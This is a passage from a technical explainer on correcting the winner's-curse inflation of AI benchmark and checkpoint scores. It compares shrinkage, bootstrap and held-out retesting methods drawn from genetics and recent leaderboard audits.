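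Forde and colleagues looked briefly at how many signals the methods need, and suggest having at least 30 independent significant ones before relying on an improvement over the raw estimates. This rule of thumb counts independent winners, not candidates. A correction that is right on average can still be wrong for any one winner, and the errors average out only over many winners. A developer who deploys a single checkpoint has one winner. If the prior is right, the posterior mean is still the best estimate for that checkpoint, but it may be further from the truth than the raw score.

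### A leaderboard with 173 models

Xu and colleagues tested an empirical Bayes correction on AI scores in a simulation built to resemble SWE-bench Verified. They fitted a model that gave each of the 173 AI systems an ability and each task a difficulty, then generated 100 artificial benchmarks from it. Because they had set the true scores, they could measure the inflation exactly.

Their correction assumes that the true scores follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. They choose a and b to fit all 173 systems' scores. A system that solves x of N tasks then gets the estimate

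(x + a) / (N + a + b).

This is the score the system would have if it had also attempted a + b extra tasks and solved a of them.

The winner's raw score was 1.41 pp too high on average. The correction removed only about 22% of this bias, leaving the score 1.10 pp too high. It also reduced the typical error, which includes random error as well as bias, from 1.97 to 1.75 pp. A resampling method on the same data left a bias of only 0.21 pp.

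The wide range of scores in the pool explains most of this. SWE-bench Verified includes both old, weak systems and the current leaders, so the fitted prior is very wide. If, for illustration, the true scores averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 20 pp, a + b would be about 5, and the prior would have only as much weight as five tasks, compared with the 500 real ones. A leader at 79.2% would move down by 0.3 pp, about the size of the correction in the simulation.

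But the selection happens among a few close rivals. On the real leaderboard, two systems tie at 79.2%, a third has 78.8%, and Xu and colleagues couldn't clearly separate the top thirteen. A prior fitted to the whole pool takes little account of this crowding. In the simulation, the raw scores at the top five ranks were 0.66 to 1.41 pp too high, yet the correction removed about 0.3 pp at each, because its size depends on how far a system is from the pool's average, not on how many rivals are close behind.

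A beta curve probably also has the wrong shape near the top. With the illustrative mean and spread, it would put about fourteen of the 173 true scores above 79.2%, but no system on the real leaderboard scores that high. Tweedie's formula could in principle account for such a sharp drop in the density. For the formula to remove the full 1.41 pp, the density would have to fall by roughly half for every 1.8 pp of score, about one standard error. However, 173 systems, with only a handful near the top, are too few to estimate that slope well.

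If the developer wants to fit the prior to a narrower pool, they have to define that pool by something other than the scores, such as release date or underlying model. Fitting it to the top thirteen alone doesn't work, because those systems ranked there partly through luck. Their average score is therefore inflated, and shrinking toward it leaves that inflation in place.

The correction also ignores the correlation between systems. Shared errors don't affect the ranking, so counting them as ordinary noise makes the correction too large. Ignoring the correlation therefore can't explain why so much inflation remained. The effect is small in a pool this wide, but it can be serious in a narrow one.

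### Sibling prompts and checkpoints

In contrast, prompts for one model, or checkpoints from one training run, are similar to each other, so shrinkage can help much more. But there are few of them from which to estimate the prior.

No developer can fit a density to sixteen scores and trust its slope at the top. It is more sensible to assume a normal prior and estimate only its mean and spread. The James–Stein estimator, which dates from 1961, does this. Let x̄ be the average of K scores and e the standard error of each. The estimator moves every score toward x̄ by the fraction

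B = (K − 3)·e² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

or all the way to x̄ if B exceeds one. For at least four candidates with independent, equally noisy normal errors, it has a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true values are. That guarantee covers the pool as a whole and not the winner in particular.

In the example of the sixteen checkpoints with 500 questions each, the mean is 70% and the true accuracies vary as much as the noise does. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2.90 pp and the best score is 75.1%, B is 0.43 and the winner's estimate shrinks to 72.9%. The winner's true accuracy in this example averages 72.6%.

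Under the normal model with K candidates, this shrinkage removes (K − 3)/(K − 2) of the winner's expected inflation before the cap at one, or 93% for sixteen candidates and half for four. The cap lowers that share somewhat, mainly in small pools or when the candidates are nearly equal. So sixteen siblings can support a much better correction than 173 assorted systems did.

The correction is less dependable in a single search. With sixteen checkpoints and a true spread equal to the noise, the shrinkage factor B should be 0.50, but its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.21. With a hundred checkpoints, the standard deviation falls to 0.07. A developer who has run many similar searches can make the correction more dependable by estimating the typical spread from them.

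Correlated errors are a bigger problem here. On 500 questions at 70% accuracy, the usual formula gives an error variance of 4.2. Suppose the checkpoints share half of this error variance, and their true accuracies also have a variance of 2.1. The variance of the scores around their average is then 2.1 + 2.1 = 4.2, the same as independent errors alone would produce. A developer who uses the usual formula concludes that all the checkpoints are equally good and reports the pool average for the winner. The right correction moves the winner's score only halfway to the pool average, so the developer's estimate is about 1.8 pp too low on average. The developer can avoid this mistake by calculating e from the question-by-question differences between checkpoints, in which the shared errors cancel.

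### When the candidates aren't alike

All these methods assume exchangeability, which means that nothing known in advance distinguishes one candidate from another. The candidates may differ a great deal in quality, as long as the developer couldn't have predicted which would be better. Efron states a slightly stronger assumption, that each true value is drawn independently from the same hidden distribution. In his 2011 paper, he discusses which other cases should influence the estimate for a given one, a problem he calls "relevance".

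Mixed pools break the assumption, and a single odd member is enough. Suppose a developer tests fifteen prompts on a small model, with true accuracies averaging 60% and a standard deviation of 1 pp, and adds one prompt on a much larger model, with a true accuracy of 75%. All the scores have a standard error of 2 pp. The large model's score raises the spread of the pool so much that a normal prior fitted to all sixteen shrinks each score by only about 21% of its distance from the average. This causes errors in both directions:

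- The large model wins almost every time, so its raw score has almost no inflation. The correction nevertheless lowers it by 3 pp, from 75% to 72% in a typical case.
- The best of the small model's prompts scores 63.9% on average but has a true accuracy of 60.8%. The correction brings it down only to about 63.3%. Fitted to the fifteen alone, the prior would have called for shrinking it by 80% of its distance from their average.

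The remedy is to shrink each candidate's score toward those of similar candidates. The developer can treat each underlying model as a separate pool, or fit a regression on features known beforehand, such as model size, and shrink each score toward its predicted value. Splitting the pool leaves fewer candidates for estimating each spread, and a lone candidate from a new model has no pool. It is better to leave that candidate's score unchanged, or to test it on new questions, than to shrink its score toward those of largely unrelated prompts.

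*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem for randomized product experiments. The method's local shrinkage factors let the amount of shrinkage differ between experiments and make the results less sensitive to the choice of prior. In a mixed pool, this should help most with a candidate whose score is far from all the others. It can't be used to determine whether a candidate slightly ahead of its siblings is better or lucky.

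Another approach assumes exchangeability only where it is easier to defend. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies comparisons between many pairs of language models. For each pair, a cheap automatic judge scores a large set of answers, and a small set with trusted labels gives a noisy estimate of the judge's bias. The method assumes that the biases for different pairs come from one distribution, but makes no such assumption about the models' true win rates.

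Suppose the judge gives one model a 60% win rate, and we estimate from the labelled answers that this is 6 points too high, with a standard error of 4. If the judge's biases across pairs average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best estimate of this bias is 6 × 9/(9 + 16), or about 2.2 points. Subtracting this gives a corrected win rate of 57.8%, while subtracting the full 6 points would give 54%. If the judge's sampling error is 1 point and independent of the error in the bias estimate, the standard error is 2.6 points with the smaller correction and 4.1 with the full one.

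This method puts no prior on the win rates, so it works even when the models have little in common, but it also doesn't shrink the win rates toward one another. A developer who picks the model with the highest corrected win rate will still tend to overestimate that model's win rate, though by less than with the noisier estimates.

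## Estimating the inflation by resampling

Empirical Bayes removed little of the leader's inflation in the SWE-bench simulation because its prior described the whole pool rather than the closely matched candidates at the top. Resampling methods estimate the inflation directly, by rerunning the selection many times on altered copies of the data and measuring how much luck raises each new winner's score.

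To create a bootstrap resample, the developer draws 500 questions at random, with replacement, from the 500 used to compare the sixteen checkpoints. Some questions appear twice or more, and about 37% don't appear at all. The developer scores all sixteen checkpoints on the resample from stored results, without running any model again, and records the winner. Suppose checkpoint 7 wins with 75.0% but scored 72.4% on the original 500 questions. The original score stands in for the true score, so the extra 2.6 pp is luck. The developer repeats this a few thousand times, averages the excess, and subtracts that average from the winning score on the original questions.

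The method needs no prior and no formula for the selection rule. If a developer averages three benchmarks and discards any checkpoint that runs too slowly, the program applies the same rule to every resample. Soave and colleagues call the bootstrap one of the most flexible corrections in genetics.

### How geneticists developed the method

Early genome scans had too few participants for researchers to set some aside, and a 2001 paper had argued that only a new sample could give a reliable estimate of the top effect. Sun and Bull (2005) used resampling to imitate a new sample. *Resampling methods to reduce the selection bias in genetic effect estimation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2005), which Sun and Bull co-wrote, describes the procedure for linkage scans. These scans look for stretches of DNA that relatives with a disease share more often than expected by chance.

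Each resample draws families with replacement. Researchers find the location with the strongest signal among the drawn families, then estimate its effect separately in those families and in the families left out. The estimated inflation is the average difference between the two estimates across all resamples with a significant result. Sun and Bull's shrinkage estimator subtracts this inflation from the original estimate. Their out-of-sample estimator is the average effect in the left-out families, and a third estimator is a weighted average of that figure and the original estimate.

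Wu and colleagues tested all three estimators on simulated scans with known disease genes, and all three reduced the bias. The shrinkage estimator did best on false hits but overcorrected real ones, while the weighted estimator did best on real hits but undercorrected false ones. They recommend shrinkage when the study had less than a 20% chance of detecting the gene, and the weighted estimator otherwise. This advice is hard to follow because that chance depends on the true effect, which the researcher is trying to estimate.

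Sun and Bull corrected only the top location. In 2011, Faye and co-workers extended the method to a whole list of SNPs. They repeat both the ranking and the significance test in every resample, so the method addresses ranking bias and threshold bias together. For example, the correction for the third-ranked SNP comes from whichever SNPs rank third in the resamples.

Faye and co-workers also fixed a flaw in the comparison with the left-out data. If the drawn people happen to make a SNP look strong, the people left out tend to make it look weak, so the difference between the two is too large. Among the sixteen equally good checkpoints, the winner's score on the drawn questions would exceed its score on the left-out questions by 5.1 pp on average, although the real inflation is 3.6 pp. Faye and co-workers estimate how far the two scores move in opposite directions and subtract that effect. For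 a plain average such as a test score, this roughly turns the left-out score back into the original score, so the estimated inflation becomes the resampled score minus the original one, as in the first example.

In *Resampling to Address the Winner's Curse in Genetic Association Analysis*, Poirier, Faye and colleagues (2015) applied the method to kidney disease in 1,361 people with type 1 diabetes. Fifteen of 1,213 SNPs passed a 1% significance test, when chance alone would have produced about twelve. The correction cut the fifteen effect estimates by 43% to 81%. A second study of the same size would have had a 90% chance of detecting the top SNP if the raw estimate were right, but only a 35% chance if the corrected one were. In simulations, the method worked well for SNPs with weak or no effects, but overcorrected those that were easy to detect.

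These methods need every participant's DNA data, which researchers can rarely share. Forde and colleagues therefore devised a version that needs only each SNP's published estimate and standard error:

1. Rank all the SNPs by z-score.
2. For each SNP, draw a new estimate from a normal distribution centred on the original estimate, with the original standard error as its standard deviation. Divide it by the standard error to get a new z-score.
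3. Rank the SNPs again by their new z-scores. For each rank, take the SNP that now holds it and subtract its original z-score from its new one.
4. Plot these differences against the original z-scores at the same ranks and fit a smooth curve.
5. Subtract the height of the curve at each SNP's original z-score from that z-score, then multiply by the standard error to return to the original units.

The method sets an effect to zero if the last step would reverse its direction, and leaves it unchanged if that step would make it larger. Faye and co-workers needed at least 100 resamples, but here one draw per SNP is enough because the curve averages over SNPs with similar ranks.

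In eight simulated settings, this version reduced the root mean squared error for significant SNPs by 15% on average. On the BMI and height data from UK Biobank, it reduced the mean squared error by about 40% (about 23% in root mean squared error). Forde and colleagues describe it as the dominant method on those four datasets, but the margin is tiny because the empirical Bayes version with a steadily falling density also reduced the mean squared error by 40%. In the first half of the diabetes data, which had only a couple of independent signals, the bootstrap tripled the error.

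### Why the ordinary bootstrap corrects too little

A resample of 500 questions adds about as much noise as the original test had, but to measured scores that already contain the noise from that test. Because that noise makes the measured scores more spread out than the true ones, the resampled contests look less close than the real one was.

The sixteen equal checkpoints show the problem. A checkpoint that measured 73% starts every resampled contest 3 pp ahead of one that measured 70%, even though their true scores are equal, so it needs less luck to win again. Under the normal model, the resampled winners exceed their original scores by 2.6 pp on average. Subtracting this from the real winner's score leaves it about 1 pp too high.

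The usual remedy is the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which dates from a 1997 paper by Bickel and colleagues. Each resample contains only m of the N tasks, so its scores are noisier by a factor of √(N/m), and leads in the original test have less effect on which candidate wins. The added noise also makes the estimated inflation too large, so the method multiplies it by √(m/N).

With K, s and e as before, the normal model's inflation formula can be rewritten to sit beside the formula for the average adjustment:

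actual inflation = κ_K · e² / √(s² + e²)

average adjustment = κ_K · e² / √(e² + (m/N)(s² + e²)).

The table applies these formulas to sixteen checkpoints and 500 questions, in percentage points.

| True spread of the checkpoints | Actual inflation | Adjustment, m = 500 | Adjustment, m = 268 | Adjustment, m = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Equal to the noise | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
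| Twice the noise | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

With 22 questions per resample, the adjustment is nearly right for equal checkpoints but about twice as large as it should be for the most varied ones. Very small resamples are so noisy that they hide real differences, so the method treats every candidate as tied. The two formulas agree when m/N equals the reliability h². A developer who chooses m therefore implicitly guesses how much the candidates really differ, as they would when choosing a prior. The guess matters less here because even the ordinary bootstrap removes 71% of the inflation in the worst case.

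### "SOTA or Luck?"

Xu and colleagues apply the m-out-of-N bootstrap to public leaderboards. They start from a matrix with one row per task and one column per model. Each entry is that model's score on that task, from 0 to 1, and a model's benchmark score is the average of its column. ("Model" here includes any surrounding software that helps it do the task.)

The method resamples whole rows, so each task it draws comes with every model's result on that task. Models that tend to fail the same tasks therefore still do so in the resamples. This accounts for the shared errors that caused problems for the shrinkage methods.

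For each rank k, the adjustment is

b(k) = √(m/N) × average over resamples of (resampled score of the model ranked k in that resample − the same model's original score).

The main audit uses 5,000 resamples and sets m to N^0.9, rounded down, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. The adjustment depends on the rank, so any model in first place would receive the same one. Lower-ranked models are adjusted too.

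Xu and colleagues prove that the method works for large benchmarks under the strong assumption that the models fall into tiers, with exactly equal true scores within each tier and a fixed gap between tiers. As the number of tasks N grows, m must grow too, but slowly enough that m/N approaches zero. The measured differences within a tier then become negligible compared with the noise in a resample, so the resamples rank those models by chance alone, as the real benchmark did. The gaps between tiers remain larger than the noise, so models from different tiers rarely swap places. Under these conditions the inflation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the error left after correction shrinks faster.

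They describe exact ties as an idealization of models too close to tell apart. The condition on m also doesn't closely match practice. With their default, m/N is 0.54 for 500 tasks and would still be 0.40 for 10,000. The proof shows that the method has the right form, but experiments are needed to determine how accurate it is on a benchmark of ordinary size.

### Two tests of the method

The first test used real scores from fourteen benchmarks. Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks into halves 200 times. Each time, they ranked the models and computed the adjustment on one half, then scored the same models on the other. The top model scored an average of 2.38 pp lower on the second half, and the adjustment reduced the average gap to 0.73 pp.

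The adjustment reduced the gap from 1.96 to 0.18 pp on SWE-bench Verified, but results varied across benchmarks. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has only 50 tasks, the adjusted score was still 3.2 pp too high. On Tau2 Airline, a simulated customer-service benchmark of the same size, it was 1.6 pp too low. The adjustment widened the gap on Tau2 Telecom and the pooled LiveBench tasks, where a clear leader's unadjusted score had fallen by only about 0.2 pp. The 200 splits of each benchmark reuse the same tasks, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result on any single benchmark.

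The second test was the simulation of SWE-bench Verified in which empirical Bayes did poorly. Xu and colleagues compared four corrections on the same 100 artificial benchmarks. The fourth, repeated half-splitting, averages the drop in score between halves over 200 splits and multiplies the average by √½, because each half has only half the tasks. *The projack* also splits the data repeatedly to correct the top results of genetic studies. The table shows the error in the winner's score.

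| Correction | Average error (pp) | Root mean squared error (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated half-splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

The ordinary bootstrap removed 68% of the inflation, close to the 71% that the normal model predicts for equally good candidates. Half-splitting removed nearly all of it, but its adjustments varied more between benchmarks, so its overall error was larger than the m-out-of-N bootstrap's.

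The methods differ much more in average error than in overall error, because most of the remaining error is ordinary sampling noise. The m-out-of-N bootstrap removes most of the bias but raises the random part of the winner's error from about 1.4 pp with no correction to about 1.5 pp. This is probably because it corrects least when luck has put a model well ahead of its rivals, which is when the most correction is needed. Such a model wins the resamples easily, so the estimated inflation is small. For any one winner, the adjusted score will often be off by a point or more.

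### The audit of fourteen benchmarks

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to the full benchmarks, which cover software engineering, customer service, instruction following and the quality of written answers. The first-place adjustment ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 pp and exceeded 1 pp on seven of the fourteen benchmarks. The table shows eight of the fourteen. Its last column gives the largest first-place adjustment that the same formula produced when Xu and colleagues varied the resample size.

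| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score (%) | Adjustment (pp) | Models in top tier | Largest adjustment (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 | 1.91 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.50 | 9 | 2.16 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 | 6.13 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 0.18 | 1 | 1.23 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 0.53 | 3 | 1.33 |
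| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.35 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 | 4.17 |
| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6 | 0.12 | 1 | 2.58 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders drop from 79.2% to 78.3%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, while the third-place model came first in 26.4%. The resamples also give each model a range of plausible ranks, which by default covers the middle 80% of its resampled ranks. Models belong to the same tier if their ranges all share at least one rank. This puts 13 of the 173 models in the top tier, or 24 with 95% ranges. A tier shows which models the tasks can't separate, but it doesn't have the guarantee of a formal confidence set for the best model.

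Xu and colleagues conclude that a developer who claims a record should lead by more than the estimated inflation of 0.9 pp. Seven of the thirteen record increases in 2025 were no larger than that. The comparison is rough, because the 0.9 pp estimate comes from the pool of models in February 2026, not from the earlier pools behind the 2025 records, and leaves out the inflation in the old records.

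Larger benchmarks would reduce the inflation, but slowly. If the leaders are truly tied, halving it takes four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the inflation to 0.5 pp, and about 63,000 to reduce it to 0.1 pp.

### How far the adjustment depends on the settings

The adjustments are all positive, but their size varies with the resample size, although Xu and colleagues describe them as stable from N^0.4 to N^0.9. The 0.90 pp for SWE-bench Verified is an average over the two tied positions. The adjustment for first place alone rises from 1.12 pp at the default of 268 tasks per resample to 1.91 pp at 12 tasks. On pooled LiveBench, the adjustment grows more than twentyfold, from 0.12 to 2.58 pp. The default gives the smallest adjustment on every benchmark, so the audit's figures are at the low end of what the method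 can produce.

To guide the choice, they simulated leaderboards with known true scores. When the models were close together, every setting in this range came within 8% of the lowest error. Larger resamples worked better when the models were far apart, and smaller ones worked better when all the models were exactly tied. But these errors are averages over every position on the leaderboard, and the middle positions have little inflation to remove. The simulations therefore support the default as a reasonable choice for the leaderboard as a whole, but they are weaker evidence for how much to subtract from the winner's score.

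The method does harm when one candidate is clearly ahead. In an example with two models, 500 tasks and true scores of 50% and 60%, the inflation is less than 0.01 pp because the better model almost always wins. The default setting still subtracts 0.18 pp on average, and using resamples of 41 tasks subtracts 0.82 pp. With true scores of 50% and 50.5%, the inflation is about 1.2 pp, and the default setting removes all but 0.2 pp. Berman and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations of product experiments, which included both the ordinary and the m-out-of-N bootstrap. Correction helped near ties, but the raw estimate often had the lowest mean squared error when one candidate was well ahead. Poirier and colleagues' overcorrected SNPs are the equivalent case in genetics.

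The developer can therefore check how often each model wins the resamples. If one model wins nearly all of them, as the pooled LiveBench leader did with 99%, the developer should leave its score alone or use the small default adjustment. If several models share the wins, some correction is worth making, and running it at two or three resample sizes will show how uncertain the size of the correction is.

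### What the method assumes about AI evaluations

The developer needs the result of every candidate on every task, including those that lost. If the developer keeps detailed results only for the five best checkpoints, the resampled contests include too few candidates and the adjustment will usually be too small. Storing the results takes little space, since the SWE-bench Verified matrix has fewer than 90,000 entries. Public records often have gaps, however, and for SWE-bench Pro, Xu and colleagues could use only the 395 tasks for which every system had a released result.

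A developer who has only overall scores and standard errors could use steps 2 and 3 of Forde and colleagues' method, averaging over many draws instead of fitting a curve. However, this would draw each checkpoint's error independently, including the part that checkpoints share, so the adjustment would be larger than one from resampling whole rows.

The pool of candidates must also be fixed before testing. A GWAS meets this condition because its list of SNPs doesn't depend on the results, and a developer who saves sixteen checkpoints before testing any of them meets it too. But suppose the developer sees that checkpoint 8 leads and trains three new versions from it. In a resample where checkpoint 5 leads, the developer would have trained new versions of checkpoint 5 instead. The matrix has no columns for those, so resampling the existing columns leaves out this part of the selection. Automated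 prompt search has the same problem at every step.

Finally, the tasks should behave like independent random draws from the population the developer cares about. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only twelve software projects, and tasks from the same project may be easy or hard together. Xu and colleagues checked this by resampling within projects, and then by shifting all of a project's tasks together. The adjustment rose only slightly, from 1.12 pp to 1.20 pp in the first check and 1.16 pp in the second, but the top tier shrank from 13 models to 4 in the second. On Tau2 Telecom, grouping the tasks into their three categories raised the adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 pp, though three groups are too few for a reliable estimate.

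Resampling the matrix doesn't capture every error. Xu and colleagues used one fixed set of results and note that variation from rerunning the models or automatic judges needs separate assessment. Resampling does capture luck that affects each task independently, because it adds to the variation between tasks, but a fault that affects a whole run shifts every score in the column and looks like a difference in ability. Resampling also can't separate ability from the advantage a model gains by seeing the tasks during training. If a developer tests ten versions privately and submits only the best, the matrix has a column for that version alone, so resampling can't account for the selection among the ten.

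## Measuring the winner again on fresh data

Thresholds, priors and resampling all estimate how much luck raised the winner's score. A new sample makes that estimate unnecessary. If a developer picks checkpoint 7 using one set of questions and then scores it on questions not used in the choice, the new score is right on average. This is true for any selection rule, even one that nobody wrote down.

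Geneticists' standard remedy is replication, in which they use one sample of people to pick out the SNPs and a second to estimate their effects. The second sample is sometimes much larger. The psoriasis scan that *The projack* re-examines compared 1,350 patients with 1,400 controls, and its replication used 5,000 of each. In a 2001 paper, Göring and co-workers found that "attempts at bias correction give unsatisfactory results" and called for new samples. Forde and colleagues credit that paper with first pointing out how hard the bias is to remove from genome-wide scans.

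Researchers who can't recruit more people have to split the sample they have, which makes real effects harder to find. A SNP whose z-score would average 5.45 in the full sample, the genome-wide threshold, has a 50% chance of passing. In half the sample, its z-score averages only 3.85, and its chance of passing falls to about 5.5%. The effect estimate also becomes noisier, because it uses only the other half. Forde and colleagues give these two drawbacks as the reason geneticists kept developing corrections.

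### Two-stage designs

Many genetic studies limit the cost by testing about a million SNPs in the first stage and only the ten to a thousand most promising ones in the second. A developer can similarly score all sixteen checkpoints on the first set of questions and only the winner on the second.

Pooling the winner's two scores uses more data, but the pooled score still contains the luck from the first stage. If sixteen equally good checkpoints each answer 500 questions and the winner answers 500 more, pooling only halves the inflation, from 3.6 percentage points to 1.8. Palmer and Pe'er (2017) note in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* that genetic studies often report such pooled estimates.

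Bowden and Dudbridge found a way to use both stages without bias. They start with the retest score, which is already unbiased, and replace it with its average over all the datasets that would have produced the same pooled score and the same first-stage ranking. This averaging reduces noise without adding bias.

For a winner chosen by score, let x be its first score, y its retest score and r the runner-up's first score. Let e₁ and e₂ be the standard errors of the first test and the retest. The pooled score is

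m = (e₂²·x + e₁²·y) / (e₁² + e₂²),

and the unbiased estimate is

m − [e₂² / √(e₁² + e₂²)] · φ(W)/Φ(W), where W = (m − r)·√(e₁² + e₂²) / e₁².

Suppose a checkpoint scores 75% on the first test and 72% on the retest, each with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The pooled score is 73.5%. If the runner-up scored 71% on the first test, the checkpoint would have come first even without luck, and the corrected estimate is 73.4%. If the runner-up scored 74%, the corrected estimate drops to 72.0%, almost the same as using the retest alone.

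For example, in the Crohn's disease data, the top SNP had an odds ratio of 1.55 in the scan and 1.16 in the replication, and it was only slightly more significant than the next SNP. The pooled estimate was 1.39. Zhong and Prentice's conditional likelihood method did not change this, because the SNP was far above the threshold, while Bowden and Dudbridge's estimator gave 1.16. For SNPs below first place, Bowden and Dudbridge's formula also uses the score of the SNP ranked just above, which can push an estimate up. The second-ranked SNP had an odds ratio of 1.38 in the scan and 1.34 in the replication, but its combined estimate was 1.39.

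In Bowden and Dudbridge's simulations, their estimator always had a smaller mean squared error than the estimate from the replication data alone. The gain was largest when the replication was small, for instance with 20,000 patients and 20,000 controls in the scan but 2,000 of each in the replication. But its mean squared error was usually larger than that of Zhong and Prentice's biased estimator, and sometimes larger than that of the plain pooled estimate. The formula also assumes independent errors, whereas the errors of sibling checkpoints are correlated. *Accounting for selection and correlation* (2016) extends the method to correlated SNPs.

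### Why scores drop on new data

The winner's curse may not be the only reason a result shrinks on retesting. Palmer and Pe'er checked how much of the shrinkage it explains in genetics. They collected 332 papers on quantitative traits, meaning traits measured on a scale, such as height. Only 100 of the papers gave enough information to analyse. These had tried to replicate 1,652 independent associations, and Palmer and Pe'er counted a replication as successful if its p-value was below 0.05.

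If the raw effect sizes had been right, 1,498 of the associations (90.7%) should have replicated. Zhong and Prentice's correction lowered the expected number to 888 (53.8%), and 793 (48%) actually replicated. The winner's curse therefore accounts for about 610 of the 705 missing replications and leaves 95 unexplained.

Palmer and Pe'er trace the remainder to two other problems. Many papers reported only the maximum size of the replication sample, even for SNPs with data from only part of it, which made replication look more likely than it was. Thirteen papers ran the scan in people of one continental ancestry and the replication in people of another. A SNP is often only a marker inherited along with the causal variant, and the two may be less closely linked in another population. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the corrected effects predicted 458 replications out of 707, and 457 occurred.

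This match is surprising, given how badly conditional likelihood did on the UK Biobank data. But a total can be right even when many individual estimates are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Palmer and Pe'er also warn that the two problems may be proxies for some other difference between the papers.

AI scores can drop for similar reasons. The new questions may be harder, come from another source or have a stricter grader. A developer can measure this part of the drop by also running candidates that nobody selected for their scores. Suppose the winner falls from 75% to 70% on the new questions, while the average of all sixteen checkpoints falls from 70% to 68%. The new questions account for about 2 points of the winner's drop, and selection and ordinary noise account for the other 3. Running only a few checkpoints, chosen at random beforehand, would take less compute but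 give a less precise estimate.

### Spending 1,000 questions

Suppose the developer has 1,000 questions and cannot get more. The sixteen checkpoints have true accuracies that average 70% with a standard deviation of 2.05 pp, and their errors are independent. The developer can use some of the questions to choose a checkpoint and report its score on the rest, or use all 1,000 to choose and then correct the winner's score. The table compares these options under the normal model. The third column is for a choice between two checkpoints with true accuracies of 70% and 72%. The typical error is the root mean squared error of the reported score.

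| Plan | True accuracy of the chosen checkpoint, on average | Chance of picking the worse of two | Average error of the report (pp) | Typical error of the report (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose on 500, report on the other 500 | 72.6% | 24% | 0 | 2.05 |
| Choose on 800, report on the other 200 | 72.8% | 19% | 0 | 3.24 |
| Choose on 1,000, no correction | 73.0% | 16% | +1.48 | 1.95 |
| Choose on 1,000, shrink with the right prior | 73.0% | 16% | 0 | 1.18 |

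Splitting the questions lowers the chosen checkpoint's true accuracy by about 0.4 pp, because 500 questions identify the best checkpoint less reliably than 1,000. The reported score is also noisy. Its typical error is slightly larger than that of the uncorrected score on all 1,000 questions, although the uncorrected score's errors are mostly in one direction.

Choosing on everything and shrinking looks best, but the last row assumes that the developer knows how much the checkpoints really differ. If the developer guesses half the true spread, the corrected score is 1.48 pp too low, as far off as with no correction. The m-out-of-N bootstrap at its default setting would subtract about 1.6 pp here, close to the right amount. The held-out score doesn't depend on any guess about the spread. It is also easier to defend to an outsider, who only has to believe that the 500 questions were kept apart.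 Splitting also takes fewer answers, 8,500 for the sixteen checkpoints and the retest compared with 16,000 when every checkpoint answers every question.

### Cross-fitting and repeated splits

Cross-fitting is meant to avoid wasting half of the questions. The developer chooses a winner on the first half and scores it on the second, then chooses again on the second half and scores that winner on the first. The average of the two scores uses all 1,000 questions, and each score comes only from questions that were not used to choose that winner. Repeating this with many random splits makes the result depend less on any one split.

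But the two halves may have different top scorers, so the average estimates how well the rule "take the top scorer on 500 questions" performs, not how well any one checkpoint does. In this example, the rule's expected accuracy is 72.6%. If a developer then deploys the top scorer on all 1,000 questions, that checkpoint's true accuracy averages 73.0%, so the estimate is about 0.4 pp too low. More splits don't shrink this gap, but larger selection sets do. If the developer selects on 900 questions and tests on the other 100, ten times over, the gap falls to about 0.05 pp.

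Even then, the estimate describes the rule's average performance over many possible sets of questions, and the checkpoint it picked this time may be better or worse. That average is the right quantity for comparing two search methods, but a developer with one checkpoint to deploy usually wants to know how good that checkpoint is.

### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, built a method called SIREN on repeated splits. It is for developers who use software to search for good prompts. The software tries many prompts on a set of development questions, up to a fixed budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and leaves a shortlist. SIREN starts when the search ends:

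1. Freeze the shortlist, and score every prompt on it on a separate pool of questions.
2. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Turn each prompt's accuracy on the scoring half into a weight. If s is the accuracy, the weight is exp(s/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole shortlist. This is the softmax function, and τ is its temperature. The main experiments set τ to 1.
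4. Average the prompts' accuracies on the held-out half, using these weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten splits in all, and average the results.

The method weights the prompts instead of picking a single top one, as is usual, because changing a few questions can switch the winner when two prompts are nearly tied. The confidence interval formula misses the variation that these switches cause. In a simulation with two candidates, intervals meant to cover the target 95% of the time covered it as little as 89.8% of the time when the method picked a single winner. With softmax weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

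SIREN computes the interval with a multiplier bootstrap. It first calculates how much each question contributed to the final estimate, both directly through the held-out scores and indirectly through the scoring halves, where the question shifts the weights. It then subtracts the average contribution from each question's contribution, multiplies the result by a random number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and adds up the products. SIREN repeats the draw 2,000 times without rerunning the models or the search, and the spread of the totals gives the interval. In each repetition, a question keeps the same random number across all models and budgets, so SIREN can also compare them while accounting for their shared questions.

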